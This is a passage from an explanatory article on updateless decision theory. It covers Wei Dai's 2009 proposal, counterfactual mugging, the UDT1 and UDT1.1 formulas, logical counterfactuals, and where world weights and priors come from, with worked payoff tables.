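# Where probabilities come from in updateless decision theory

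## What does updateless decision theory say?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Updateless decision theory (UDT) is one proposal in that field, put forward by the computer engineer Wei Dai in August 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Its central idea is that an agent should rank its choices by their effect on all the worlds it cared about at the start, including worlds that its own observations seem to have ruled out. Most of the literature on UDT consists of forum posts and comment threads, and much of it concerns one gap in the proposal, which is that nobody has fully explained where the probabilities come from.

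In the ordinary theory of choice, an agent has a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it, and a probability for each outcome given each choice. The expected utility of a choice is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability, and the agent should take the choice with the highest expected utility. For example, a raffle ticket with a one-in-ten chance of $20 has an expected value of $2, so an agent that values money dollar for dollar should buy it at $1 but not at $3.

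An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before it looks at the evidence. The agent updates by ruling out the possibilities that the evidence contradicts and scaling up the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one. If an urn holds five red balls and five white ones, the prior probability that the first ball drawn is red is 1/2. After the agent draws a red ball and keeps it out, four of the remaining nine are red, so the probability that the next ball is red is 4/9.

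A policy is a complete plan that maps every possible input to an output. "Umbrella if the sky is grey, no umbrella if it is blue" is a policy, while picking up the umbrella this morning is a single action. In most of life, you end up doing the same thing whether you choose the best policy in advance or wait for the evidence and then choose the best action, but UDT is about the cases where the two approaches lead to different actions.

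### A coin that has already landed

Vladimir Nesov posted the standard case, *Counterfactual Mugging*, in March 2009. A commenter pointed out that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported a very similar case in 2007, from conversations with Joshua Von Korff. Nesov's story features Omega, a stock character in these puzzles who never lies and can work out what you would do even in situations that never arise.

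Omega tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over the $100 on tails. You will never meet Omega again, and your answer has no other consequences. You heard about the game only after the coin had landed, so you had no chance to sign a contract that would bind you to pay.

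An agent that updates on the coin now gives heads a probability of zero. Paying costs $100 and brings in nothing, so it refuses. Before the toss, though, the same agent with the same tastes would have done a different sum for the policy of paying:

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

| Policy | If heads | If tails | Expected gain before the toss | Expected gain after seeing tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
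| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

LessWrong's reference entry on UDT treats this as a case of dynamic inconsistency, which means that an agent would commit to one choice if asked early and makes another when the moment comes. People who set an alarm at night and silence it in the morning are familiar with the problem. Here, however, nobody's tastes have changed and nobody is weak-willed. The two leading theories of rational choice both produce the reversal. Causal decision theory counts only what a choice brings about, evidential decision theory counts whatever the choice is evidence for, and an agent of either kind turns Omega down after the toss although it would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand. (For the causal agent "beforehand" has to mean before Omega takes the scan of it that the prediction rests on. After that,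 it regards the prediction as out of its hands.)

Hardly anyone disputes that you should commit to paying in advance if you can, according to LessWrong's entry on counterfactual mugging. The disagreement is over whether you should pay if you didn't. One commenter under Nesov's post defended paying by asking readers to imagine the coin had landed heads and Omega apologised, saying it would have given you $10,000 but had predicted that you would refuse to pay on tails. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays, and being that sort of person means paying when the coin lands tails, as it now has. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that the coin had already landed tails before the conversation began, that there is no second round, and that handing over $100 does not raise the chance of getting $10,000.

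Both have the facts right, but they disagree about whether to judge the choice from before the coin toss or after it. Repeating the story does not settle that. Nesov left open whether giving up the $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit is an example of winning.

Refusing to pay is harder to defend in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, a later variant that Chris Leong and a forum member called Cousin_it proposed independently. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An updating agent that sees heads reasons that paying now can't affect the prize, which depends on what it would have done on tails, so it keeps its money. It reasons the same way on tails, so it gets nothing on either side, while an agent that always pays gains $9,900 on both. In Nesov's original, someone who refuses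 can at least say that he is $100 richer in the world that actually happened, but here the agent that always pays does better in that world. This is good evidence that behaviour in branches that never happen can matter to a sensible agent, but it doesn't prove that you should pay in the original, where the person who pays on tails does lose $100.

### Keeping every world on the books

Dai's answer to the mugging begins by redefining what a choice is. Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI, which receives a string of memories and sensory data as input and has to pick an output. Each way the universe might be is also represented by a program, called a world-program, which may call the agent's algorithm as a subroutine. For example, a world-program for the tails side of Nesov's story calls it when Omega asks for the money. The execution history of a world-program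 is the full record of what happens when it runs. In this example, the coin lands tails, the agent pays, and its balance drops from $100 to zero. Choosing means determining what the algorithm returns on a given input, and therefore how every program that depends on that output will run.

An updateless agent that sees tails still considers the heads-program. It compares how both programs would run if its algorithm answered "pay" with how both would run if its algorithm answered "refuse". In the heads-program, Omega never asks the agent for money, but its prediction depends on what the algorithm returns on tails. Answering "pay" therefore loses $100 in the tails-program and gains $10,000 in the heads-program. If the two programs carry equal weight, the agent pays, even though it never promised to.

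A UDT agent still uses evidence, even though it doesn't update its probabilities. Most worlds that the evidence excludes don't depend on what the agent does next, so they contribute the same amount to every option and cancel out of the comparison. Dai points out that the agent can ignore these worlds without setting their probabilities to zero and rescaling the rest. He illustrates this with the urn. Its ten balls can come out in 10! (about 3.6 million) orders, and each order is one way for the world-program to run. The agent forecasts each ball, under a scoring rule that gives the best average score to honest probabilities. The forecast it makes after seeing a single red ball affects the score only in orders that begin with red. The second ball is also red in 4/9 of those orders, so the best forecast is 4/9, the same probability that updating gives. A UDT agent and an updating agent choose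 differently only when a world that the evidence has excluded still depends on the choice.

Nesov's puzzle was one of several Dai had in mind. Dai's *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012) includes two kinds of uncertainty that ordinary probability handles badly.

Indexical uncertainty is uncertainty about which observer or copy one is, or which world one is in, when one knows all the facts about the whole. A woman who will wake on Monday, lose her memory of it and wake again on Tuesday may know everything about this arrangement and still not know which day it is when she wakes. Under ordinary decision theory, she needs a probability that it is Monday before she can act. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) describes Dai's solution as acting as though there were no fact about which day it is, so she chooses for both days until she learns which one it is. Dai later recalled, in *UDT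 shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, that puzzles about observers first led him toward an updateless approach.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things you already know. For example, the definition of pi fixes its trillionth digit, but almost anyone would bet on that digit as if it were random. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) gives another example. Two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, are about to multiply 123 by 456. You know the exact starting state of each machine, so in the usual sense you have no physical uncertainty. But if you then learn that the one on Mars shows 56,088, you become confident that the one on Venus does too, before any signal could have travelled between them. You didn't know the product of 123 and 456, and both displays depend on it.

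Omega predicts the agent's choice without seeing it, using some method of its own to work out what the agent's algorithm returns. The agent therefore needs a way to judge how likely the prediction is to match the answer it is about to give. As Dai acknowledged, no theory of logical uncertainty was available in 2009, so he assumed that the agent has a "mathematical intuition", a component that somehow forms beliefs about the consequences of each output. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, restated the proposal more pedantically but also left that component undefined.

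According to Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*, Dai's August post did not use the phrase "updateless decision theory", though a note he added later does. Dai presented the post as an attempt to piece together a theory because Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish his own, "timeless" decision theory soon. Six days later Yudkowsky published a summary of that theory, in which he credited Nesov and Dai with "their updateless decision theory". The ideas go back to emails that Dai sent to a mailing list on theories of everything in 1999 and 2006. In February 2010 Dai revised the theory so that the agent picks a whole policy at once instead of an output for the input it has received. People now call the revised version UDT1.1 and the original UDT1.

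### Where do the halves come from?

The sum that favours paying gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009), published a few weeks before Dai's post, asked where these probabilities come from. Omega says the coin was fair, so each side had an even chance until Omega revealed the result, but by the time you hear any of this the coin has already landed tails. The probabilities also can't be shares of reality, with heads in half of all actual worlds, because Nesov specified in a postscript that the coin is deterministic and gives the same result in the overwhelming majority of the parallel worlds of quantum mechanics. In another version, Omega uses the 10,000th digit of pi instead of a coin, so it asks the losing agent to give up $100 for the sake of a mathematically impossible world.

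With stakes like Nesov's, the exact probability of heads hardly matters, because paying is the better policy as long as that probability started out above 1 in 101. But it is easy to build cases where the probabilities do matter, and a commenter in the original thread built one. No-mega is as trustworthy as Omega and gives $10,000 to anybody who would have refused Omega's request. If you might meet either of them, then with the story's payoffs, paying Omega is the better policy only if the chance of meeting No-mega is below about 33 per cent. Another commenter could not see which probabilities an updateless agent was supposed to use in such a calculation. The ones from before it knew which of the two it had met seemed perversely out of date to the commenter, but its current ones take into account that the coin landed tails, which makes paying a pure loss.

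For an agent that updates, a badly chosen prior tends to matter less as evidence comes in. This doesn't happen for a UDT agent in cases like these, because the worlds that the evidence excluded keep their original weight. The agent therefore needs a good prior, and it is hard to say what makes a prior good.

Ordinary decision theory doesn't have to explain where probabilities come from, because it takes a probability and a utility as given and works out the choice. UDT takes a utility over the execution histories of programs. The coin's probabilities of 1/2 for each side can go into that utility as weights on the world-programs, but the chance that Omega's prediction matches the agent's answer has to come from the mathematical intuition. Dai's post does not derive either number from anything more basic, and it leaves open whether anyone could.

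## How does the algorithm turn programs and probabilities into a choice?

Dai's decision rule fits on one line once its parts have names. The agent is a program, S. Its designer writes into it a list of world-programs that it cares about, P1, P2, P3 and so on, and a utility function U that scores how those programs run. Given an input X, the agent has to return an output. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* it goes about this as follows:

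1. It lists every output Y that it could return.
2. For each Y, it looks inside the world-programs and uses its mathematical intuition to form a probability distribution, P_Y, over the ways they might all run if it returned Y on input X.
3. It multiplies the utility of each of these ways by its probability under P_Y and adds up the results.
4. It returns the output with the highest total, which Dai calls Y*.

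In symbols, Y* is the output Y that maximises

Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, …⟩) × U(⟨E1, E2, …⟩)

where E1 stands for one way P1 might run, E2 for one way P2 might run, and so on, and the sum covers every combination. (The notation is a little unkind: P1 and P2 are programs, while P_Y is a probability distribution.) U scores the whole combination at once, so the agent can have preferences about how events in one world-program go together with events in another.

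The choice of output affects this sum through the subscript in P_Y, because the agent forms a separate distribution over histories for each output it considers, while U stays the same. One reader couldn't see this, since P_Y and U both take only histories as arguments. If the mathematical intuition returned the same distribution for every output, all the options would tie, whatever the agent wanted. Everything that other decision theories would call the consequences of a choice therefore has to come from the mathematical intuition, which Dai left undefined. When another reader asked how the agent gets the distribution, Dai replied that he was working on a better formulation with people from a recent workshop, and suggested waiting for it.

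The post does describe which consequences the intuition has to track. When a world-program calls S, S's output affects the rest of its run, and Dai calls these effects computational consequences. A world-program that never calls S might still contain a different subroutine that always gives the same answers as S, or always gives the first bit of them. The agent's output then bears on how that program runs too, and Dai calls this wider class logical consequences.

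Rice's theorem rules out any general method for deciding non-trivial questions about what programs do, so no agent can work out all the answers. Dai responded in the comments that an AI has to use methods that sometimes return wrong answers, and so needs some way of handling mathematical uncertainty. This is why the mathematical intuition returns probabilities instead of proofs.

### What the designer has to supply

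McAllister gives the exact types. Given the sequence of programs, anyone who wants to specify a UDT1 algorithm must also specify:

- a set of inputs that the algorithm might receive
- a set of outputs that it might produce
- for each program, a set of execution histories that the program might produce, as far as the algorithm or its writers know
- a utility function U, which assigns a real number to each sequence of histories, one history per program
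- a mathematical intuition M, which takes an input X, an output Y and a sequence of histories E, and returns the probability M(X, Y, E) that the programs would run that way if the algorithm returned Y on X

M(X, Y, E) is Dai's P_Y(E) with the input X written as an explicit argument. The agent uses the input only to identify which of its own answers it is now choosing.

The formalism requires only that M's values be non-negative and add up to one for each pair of input and output. They don't have to be accurate, or even sensible. For example, M could assign probability one to the moon exploding if the agent pays Omega, and it would still satisfy the definition. McAllister notes in a footnote that Dai generally seems to assume M can read the full source code of the world-programs, but the formalism doesn't need this. M only needs enough information about the programs to produce probabilities.

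### The mugging as a program

Dai wrote counterfactual mugging as a few lines of Python that show where each number goes. The program takes the result of the coin toss as its argument, so it amounts to two world-programs, P("heads") and P("tails"). In Dai's version, Omega asks for money on heads and hands out the prize on tails, the reverse of Nesov's story.

Both programs start the AI with a balance of $100. P("heads") calls S on the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if S returns "give $100". P("tails") calls a function named Omega_Predict, which forecasts what S would return on "heads", and adds $10,000 if the forecast is that S would pay. Dai states the AI's goal as maximising

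0.5 × U(balance after P("heads")) + 0.5 × U(balance after P("tails"))

and takes the utility of a balance to be the balance itself, in dollars.

Now let *a* be the probability, according to the mathematical intuition, that Omega_Predict forecasts payment if S pays. Let *b* be the probability that it forecasts payment if S refuses. There are four combinations of histories to consider:

| Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Utility of the pair | Probability if S pays | Probability if S refuses |
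|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10,100 | 5,050 | a | 0 |
| $0 | $100 | 50 | 1 − a | 0 |
| $100 | $10,100 | 5,100 | 0 | b |
| $100 | $100 | 100 | 0 | 1 − b |

The third column is U and the last two are M. Multiplying and adding gives

expected utility of paying = 5,050a + 50(1 − a) = 50 + 5,000a

expected utility of refusing = 5,100b + 100(1 − b) = 100 + 5,000b

Paying is the better choice when 5,000(a − b) > 50, or a − b > 0.01. Dai says only that paying has to make the favourable forecast more likely "by a sufficiently large margin". With these payoffs, the margin must exceed one percentage point.

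The choice depends on the difference between *a* and *b*. If Omega_Predict forecasts payment 99 per cent of the time whatever S does, *a* and *b* are both 0.99 and the agent should refuse, because paying costs it $100 on heads and gains it nothing on tails. If *a* is only 0.03 but *b* is 0.01, the agent should pay, even though Omega will almost certainly give it nothing.

Dai didn't show the code of Omega_Predict, and *a* and *b* depend on that code. Suppose the function runs a copy of S on the input "heads". Then the tails-program does call S after all, and an agent that traces the call can see that *a* is 1 and *b* is 0. Paying scores 5,050 and refusing scores 100, and the difference of 4,950 matches the gain from paying in Nesov's version. If the function ignores S and always returns the same forecast, *a* equals *b*. The hard cases are in between. For example, Omega might use a shortcut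 that the agent can read but can't follow to the end in the time it has, so the agent has to judge the result of a calculation it hasn't finished.

The two factors of 0.5 have a different origin. They are part of the goal, and the designer wrote them there before the agent computed anything. The intuition never has to consider whether the coin is fair. Suppose the designer had written *w* for the heads side and 1 − *w* for the tails side. The condition for paying would then be

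a − b > 0.01 × w / (1 − w)

so a designer who puts 0.9 on heads gets an agent that needs a margin of nine percentage points before it pays. Changing *w* changes the agent's goal, while changing *a* or *b* changes its opinion about how a program runs.

One of Dai's readers suggested a way to do without *a* and *b*. The world-program contains a call to an oracle that always returns whatever the agent will output. To evaluate an option, the agent puts that option in place of the oracle's answer and simulates the world, so the prediction is right by construction. But whoever writes the program must first decide that Omega should appear in it as an oracle, and that decision already settles the question *a* and *b* were supposed to answer. Dai asked how an AI that met Omega in real life would know to model it that way, which has no obvious good answer.

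Dai presented this proposal as provisional. The sum treats *a* and *b* like the odds on a die, but if Omega_Predict is a fixed program, only one of its answers is possible and the agent hasn't worked out which. Dai didn't claim to know that maximising expected utility is the right response to that kind of ignorance, and called it a "temporary placeholder". When a commenter said he had found a consistent decision algorithm, he replied that he hadn't yet, because the proposal had "huge gaps". He also listed as a major open problem how to translate preferences about the physical universe into preferences about programs. In the mugging the translation is easy, since the AI's preferences depend only on a variable called AI_balance.

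### Two copies who must disagree

Dai fixed a different gap first. UDT1 picks an output for the input it has received. Dai had assumed that an agent that chose well on every input would follow the best policy overall, but in February 2010 he described a case where it might not.

Omega tells you that it has just copied you and numbered the copies 1 and 2. You are copy 1. Each copy must choose A or B without communicating with the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10; otherwise, neither gets anything. Both copies run the same code and want the same things.

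This is easy for two people who can talk beforehand. For UDT1, it depends on how the intuition relates the agent's choice to the other copy's. If returning A on input 1 implies that the other copy returns A on input 2, then by symmetry returning B implies that the other copy returns B, and both options look worthless. If returning A implies that the other copy returns B, then, again by symmetry, returning B implies that it returns A, and both options look equally good. The agent might as well choose A, but the other copy reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

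Replacing certainties with probabilities doesn't help. Let *p* be the chance that the other copy makes the same choice, whichever choice that is. Then A and B both have an expected total of $20 × (1 − *p*), so they tie at every value of *p*. A tie-breaking rule such as "take the first in the alphabet" then makes both copies choose A.

Dai's repair, UDT1.1, has the agent set its input aside and compare whole policies. There are four here:

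| Policy | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → A, 2 → A | A | A | $0 |
| 1 → B, 2 → B | B | B | $0 |
| 1 → A, 2 → B | A | B | $20 |
| 1 → B, 2 → A | B | A | $20 |

The last two tie, but this is harmless because both copies run the same comparison and break the tie the same way, say in favour of "1 → A, 2 → B". Each copy looks up its own number only after that, so copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B.

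In McAllister's notation, the intuition loses an argument. M(X, Y, E) becomes M(f, E), where *f* is a policy, and the value is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the algorithm implemented *f*. The agent finds the policy f* with the highest expected utility,

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

and returns f*(X). The calculation doesn't involve the input, so an agent that remembers f* never has to repeat it.

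The change also leaves less for the intuition, M, to determine. Under UDT1, M had to determine how the agent's answer to one input bears on its answer to another. A UDT1.1 policy already contains both answers, and in the two-copy problem you can find the history for each policy just by running the program.

### Could a better intuition have saved UDT1?

In a later argument on the forum, one participant maintained that UDT1 could win the game unchanged, given the right intuition. On input 1, the intuition would be certain that returning A leads to the outputs A and B, while returning B leads to B and B. On input 2, it would be certain that returning A leads to A and A, while returning B leads to A and B. Copy 1 would then return A and copy 2 would return B, and they would collect the money. This agent counts as a UDT1 agent because Dai had never said how the intuition works.

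Another participant called this cheating, because choosing the intuition to suit the problem can make an agent take any action, including the worst one. The intuition is supposed to be a general procedure that takes in programs and returns probabilities, so its values shouldn't be set separately for each game.

The first participant then tried to derive the same intuition from general conditions. The intuition's forecasts should be certain and come true, and it should also be right about what would have happened if only one copy had answered differently. In Dai's game, every intuition that meets these conditions wins. But two intuitions meet them, one for each way the two copies can give different answers, and nothing in the conditions favors either. The critic added that an agent with no reason to expect one outcome over the other shouldn't be certain of either.

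A small change to the payoffs makes the problem worse. Suppose each copy gets $10 if both choose A, $5 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. If the intuition assigns probability 1 to the other copy choosing B, each copy chooses B, so the prediction is correct. The prediction that a copy switching to A alone would get nothing is also correct. The intuition meets all the conditions, yet each copy gets $5 instead of $10. UDT1.1 compares the four policies and has both copies choose A.

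Comparing whole policies takes a lot of computation, though. With two possible outputs, an agent that might receive 10 different inputs has 1,024 policies to compare, and one that might receive 100 has about 10³⁰. Dai's inputs contain everything the agent remembers, so a realistic agent would have far more policies to compare. If the set of policies is infinite, there may be no best one. Dai presented UDT1 as a brute-force search only for simplicity and expected a real agent to use a cleverer method. Diffractor's *UDT1.01* (2024), a series of ten forum posts, attempts to adapt the theory to agents with limited computing power.

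UDT1.1 does not help with the mugging, because the world-programs there depend only on the answer the agent gives on "heads". Comparing policies therefore means comparing "pay" with "refuse", and the agent still needs *a* and *b*. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) name policy selection and logical counterfactuals as two separate recent insights in decision theory. A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would be true if some piece of mathematics were different, and at least one of *a* and *b* must involve such a claim. S is a fixed program. If it pays on "heads", then *b* is the probability of a favourable forecast supposing that S refuses, a supposition that is mathematically false, like 2 + 2 = 5. Ordinary logic cannot supply this probability, because anything follows from a contradiction.

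Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later developed, has the same difficulty. It also tells an agent to ask what would happen if its decision function returned one output or another. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly say the agent must suppose something mathematically impossible, but don't explain how to compute the probabilities of outcomes under that supposition.

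## Which probabilities are already inside the utility function?

In the mugging, the coin's two factors of 0.5 are part of the agent's goal because Dai wrote them there. *Towards a New Decision Theory* also gives a general condition for doing this. A designer who doesn't know which program our universe is has to state preferences about every program it might be. If what she wants to happen in one program doesn't depend on what happens in another, she can express her preferences as a probability distribution over the programs plus a utility function for each one. The utility of a whole combination of histories is then a weighted sum:

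U(⟨E1, E2, …⟩) = w1 × u1(E1) + w2 × u2(E2) + …

Here u1 scores a run of P1 alone, u2 scores a run of P2 alone, and so on. The world weights w1, w2 and the rest are non-negative and add up to one. If an agent were unsure which world it was in and used these weights as its probabilities, it would calculate its expected utility with the same formula. The weights therefore act as a prior, although the designer fixed them as part of the goal. How she should choose them is a separate and hard question.

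U can be any function of the whole combination, not only a weighted sum, so it may contain no weights. Forum writers have sometimes overlooked this. After Nesov objected, one of them added a footnote restricting his argument to utility functions that split into a weighted sum.

### How equal weights reproduce Bayesian forecasts

The agent's forecasts for the urn of five red and five white balls show how world weights work when the agent receives evidence. Dai took the example from Yudkowsky's earlier post, *Priors as Mathematical Objects*.

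The world-program takes a number n from 1 to 10! and uses it to choose the order of the ten balls. It divides n by 10 and uses the remainder to pick the first ball. It then divides the whole-number part of the result by 9 and uses the remainder to pick the second ball, and so on down to the last. Each order comes up for exactly one value of n. The agent's goal is to maximize its average score over all the runs, so every run has the same weight.

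The score is logarithmic. If the agent gives red a probability of q, it scores log₂ q when the ball is red and log₂(1 − q) when it is white. Neither score can be above zero. A confident forecast scores close to zero if it is right and far below zero if it is wrong.

The forecast of 4/9 after one red ball follows from these weights. S receives the history "red" in the 1,814,400 runs that begin with a red ball. The second ball is red in 806,400 of these and white in 1,008,000, so a forecast of q contributes

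806,400 × log₂ q + 1,008,000 × log₂(1 − q)

to the total score. This is highest when q = 806,400 / 1,814,400 = 4/9. An updating agent would delete the runs that begin with a white ball and double the weight of the others, so that the weights again added up to one. But doubling the whole expression doesn't change which q makes it highest, so the UDT agent can skip that step.

Dai printed the run for n = 1,222,222, in which the balls come out red, red, white, white, red, red, red, white, white, white. The agent's forecasts for red are 1/2, 4/9, 3/8, 3/7, 1/2, 2/5 and 1/4, followed by three zeros once the red balls have run out. Its final score is −7.98, which is log₂(1/252). Five red and five white balls can form 252 colour sequences, and the same policy scores −7.98 on each. An agent that ignored the balls and forecast 1/2 each time would score −10.

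Dai also describes a cruder way to find these forecasts. The agent generates a random function from histories to forecasts, calculates the average score it would get by using it, and repeats this many times. The best function it finds will probably be close to the optimum. This search contains no rule for learning from evidence, but the agent still ends up forecasting like a Bayesian because its goal is an average over runs.

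With other weights it would learn differently. Whatever the weights are, the best forecast after one red ball is the total weight of the runs that begin red, red, divided by the total weight of the runs that begin with red. That is the definition of a conditional probability. Yudkowsky's post makes the corresponding point about priors, which is that the 1/2 an observer gives for the first ball is not the prior. The prior is a distribution over whole sequences of balls, and very different distributions can all give 1/2 for the first ball:

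| How the designer spreads the weight | First ball red | Second ball red, after a red first ball |
|---|---|---|
| Equally over all orders of five red and five white balls | 1/2 | 4/9 |
| Equally over the eleven possible mixtures, from no red balls to ten, and over the orders within each | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Equally over all 1,024 colour sequences of ten balls | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the first row, drawing a red ball makes the next one less likely to be red, because the urn now has one fewer red ball. In the second row, it makes the next one more likely to be red, because it suggests that the urn held mostly red balls. An agent with the weights in the third row could see nine red balls in a row and still forecast a 1/2 chance that the tenth will be red. Yudkowsky notes that an updating agent with the same prior never learns anything either, so this fault isn't peculiar to UDT. A designer who picks the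 world weights therefore also decides what the agent will count as evidence for what.

### Chocolate in two worlds

In a 2011 comment thread, a forum member used chocolate to explain how general U can be. You might care about the total chocolate you get in P1 and P2. Someone who thinks of the two worlds as possibilities would call this a 50/50 prior, because the total is twice the equally weighted average. You might instead care about the product of the two amounts, which is harder to interpret as uncertainty about which world you are in.

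The commenter gave no figures, so the calculations here are this report's own illustration. The agent can choose between (9, 0), (0, 9) and (4, 4), where (9, 0) means nine bars in P1 and none in P2. The weight on P1 is w.

| Option | Weighted number of bars | Square roots, equal weights | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 0) | 9w | 1.5 | 0 |
| (0, 9) | 9(1 − w) | 1.5 | 0 |
| (4, 4) | 4 | 2 | 16 |

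If the agent simply adds up weighted bars, (4, 4) never comes first, because the scores of the other two options always total 9 and so one of them is at least 4.5. But a set of weights may still describe the preferences of an agent that picks (4, 4), since the agent may value each extra bar less than the one before. If the utility of a number of bars is its square root, (4, 4) wins with equal weights, and with any w between 1/3 and 2/3. People buy insurance for much the same reason.

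As long as every amount is above zero, we can't tell from an agent's choices between definite amounts whether it multiplies the two amounts or adds their logarithms. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so both methods rank the options the same way.

They differ when the agent is unsure how the programs will run. Suppose that, as far as the agent can tell, the trillionth digit of pi is as likely to be even as odd. In P2 you get nine bars if the digit is even and one bar if it is odd, whatever the agent does. In P1 the agent can choose the same bet or the opposite one. The same bet gives an even lottery over (9, 9) and (1, 1), while the opposite bet gives an even lottery over (1, 9) and (9, 1). For an agent that cares about the product,

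same bet: 0.5 × 81 + 0.5 × 1 = 41

opposite bet: 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 9 = 9

For an agent with a weighted sum, the expected utilities are

same bet: 0.5 × [w1u1(9) + w2u2(9)] + 0.5 × [w1u1(1) + w2u2(1)]

opposite bet: 0.5 × [w1u1(1) + w2u2(9)] + 0.5 × [w1u1(9) + w2u2(1)]

Both lines contain the same four terms in a different order, so the agent is indifferent. This holds for any weights and any utility within each world, including square roots and logarithms. An agent that strictly prefers one of these bets therefore has a utility function that doesn't split.

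The example also shows that a shortcut UDT agents use doesn't always work. P2 never calls the agent, and it runs the same way whichever bet the agent chooses. Dai writes that the agent can safely ignore such programs. This is true if U is a weighted sum, because P2 then adds the same amount to every option, as the runs beginning with white did in the urn. The agent that cares about the product can't ignore P2, because the value of a bar in P1 depends on how many bars there are in P2.

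A general U is also much more work to specify. If there are ten world-programs and each can run in ten ways, a weighted sum needs 100 utilities and ten weights, while a general U may need a separate utility for each of ten billion combinations. The mathematical intuition also has to assign probabilities to combinations of the programs' histories, whereas a weighted sum only requires the probability of each program running in each way.

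### Should preferences split between worlds?

In ordinary decision theory, the Axiom of Independence makes preferences split. Dai discussed the axiom in *Indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009), a post he wrote about two months before he set out UDT. It says that you prefer A to B if and only if you prefer a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise to the same gamble with B in place of A. C is the same in both gambles, so it shouldn't affect the choice. This seems reasonable if p is the probability that a possible world is the actual one, because only one of the worlds is real and what you want there shouldn't depend on what would have happened in another.

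Dai thought this reasoning failed for indexical uncertainty, where the alternatives are places in the same world. In his example, someone copies you in your sleep, and you and your copy wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want to make sure at least one of you gets a working vaccine, and since you will both press the same button, you should press C.

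Suppose that exactly one of the vaccines works and that each is equally likely to be the one. If you both press A, either both of you are protected or neither is, so the chance of meeting your goal is 1/2. If you both press C, exactly one of you is protected, so the chance is 1. But your *own* chance of being protected is 1/2 with every button, however likely you think it is that you are the original. Like the two chocolate bets, the buttons differ only in how the outcomes in the two places are correlated, and you can't capture that difference by weighting the places.

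One reader replied that the puzzle disappears if you treat the copies as two players in a game. Dai accepted that game theory handles the case but pointed out that its solution never uses the probability of being at a particular location.

Nesov argued in the comments that the problem extends beyond copies. He thought independence is only an approximation under any kind of uncertainty, because agents in different possible worlds can trade with each other. In the thread's example, two worlds branch off with equal probability, and each contains an agent that can produce either a small amount of what it wants or a larger amount of what the other agent wants. Judged from before the branching, both agents do better if each produces what the other wants.

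This doesn't show that the utility function fails to split, because the benefit from the trade is an ordinary average with a weight of 1/2 on each branch. Dai's post distinguishes locations that interact physically from locations that interact in one's preferences. In counterfactual mugging, the agent's action in one world changes its balance in another because Omega predicts it, but a weighted sum of the balances still works. Weights fail only when the value of what happens in one world depends on what happens in the other.

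Some ordinary preferences do seem to be like that. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026), a forum post that argues for giving up the axiom, discusses a parent with two children and one car to give them. The parent would be equally happy for either child to have it but would rather toss a coin than pick one. If heads and tails are two worlds, the parent prefers to give the car to a different child in each, and doesn't mind which child gets it on heads. No weighted sum can produce this preference, for the same reason that none could produce a preference for one of the chocolate bets.

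Defenders of independence reply that a car won in a fair toss is a different outcome from a car given out of favouritism, so the description of each outcome should mention the toss. *On The Independence Axiom* objects that if outcomes are described in that much detail, no behaviour could violate the axiom. UDT can accommodate both sides, because U scores complete combinations of histories and can give a higher number to those that treat the children fairly. The designer can then no longer describe her preferences with one weight and one utility function for each world.

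The same post quotes Scott Garrabrant, a decision theory researcher, as calling the whole concept of expected utility maximisation a mistake. Every argument for it that he knows of assumes that after an observation you stop caring about the worlds where you would have observed something else, which an updateless agent doesn't do. This removes one reason to think preferences must split, but it doesn't show that they shouldn't. An agent can still care about every world and add them up with fixed weights, as Dai's agent does in the mugging.

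The argument that only one world is real is weaker if many worlds are real. Dai suggested that a general decision theory should by default assume the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure also exists physically. On that hypothesis, two world-programs are more like two cities than like two possibilities, and wanting at least one of them to flourish is no stranger than wanting at least one copy to be immune. Dai allowed for agents whose preferences across worlds interact, but he didn't argue that preferences ought to interact this way.

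Dai lets U combine the world-programs in any way the designer likes, but his rule always takes an ordinary average over the logical probabilities. How the designer represents an uncertain event therefore affects how the agent can value its outcomes. If she writes one world-program for an even digit of pi and another for an odd digit, the agent can care about the product of what happens in the two. If she writes a single program that calculates the digit, the agent has to average over the two ways it might run. In a March 2026 comment under *On The Independence Axiom*, Dai wrote that UDT came partly from asking what happens without independence, and that, as far as he knew, whether to maximise expected utility under mathematical uncertainty was still an open problem.

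## What could fix the weights on possible worlds?

A designer who writes world weights into a utility function has to get the numbers from somewhere. Dai was already asking where in December 2001, on a mailing list whose members took seriously the idea that all possible universes exist. Dai's *relevance of the real measure* (2001) describes a case with only two possible universes. Universe A has a measure of 0.9 and universe B has a measure of 0.1, where "measure" is supposed to be an objective fact about how much each universe counts. Their histories are identical until an experiment comes out one way in A and the other way in B. Before the experiment, you can bet $10 at even odds on the result that occurs in A. The standard calculation is

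0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $10 = $8

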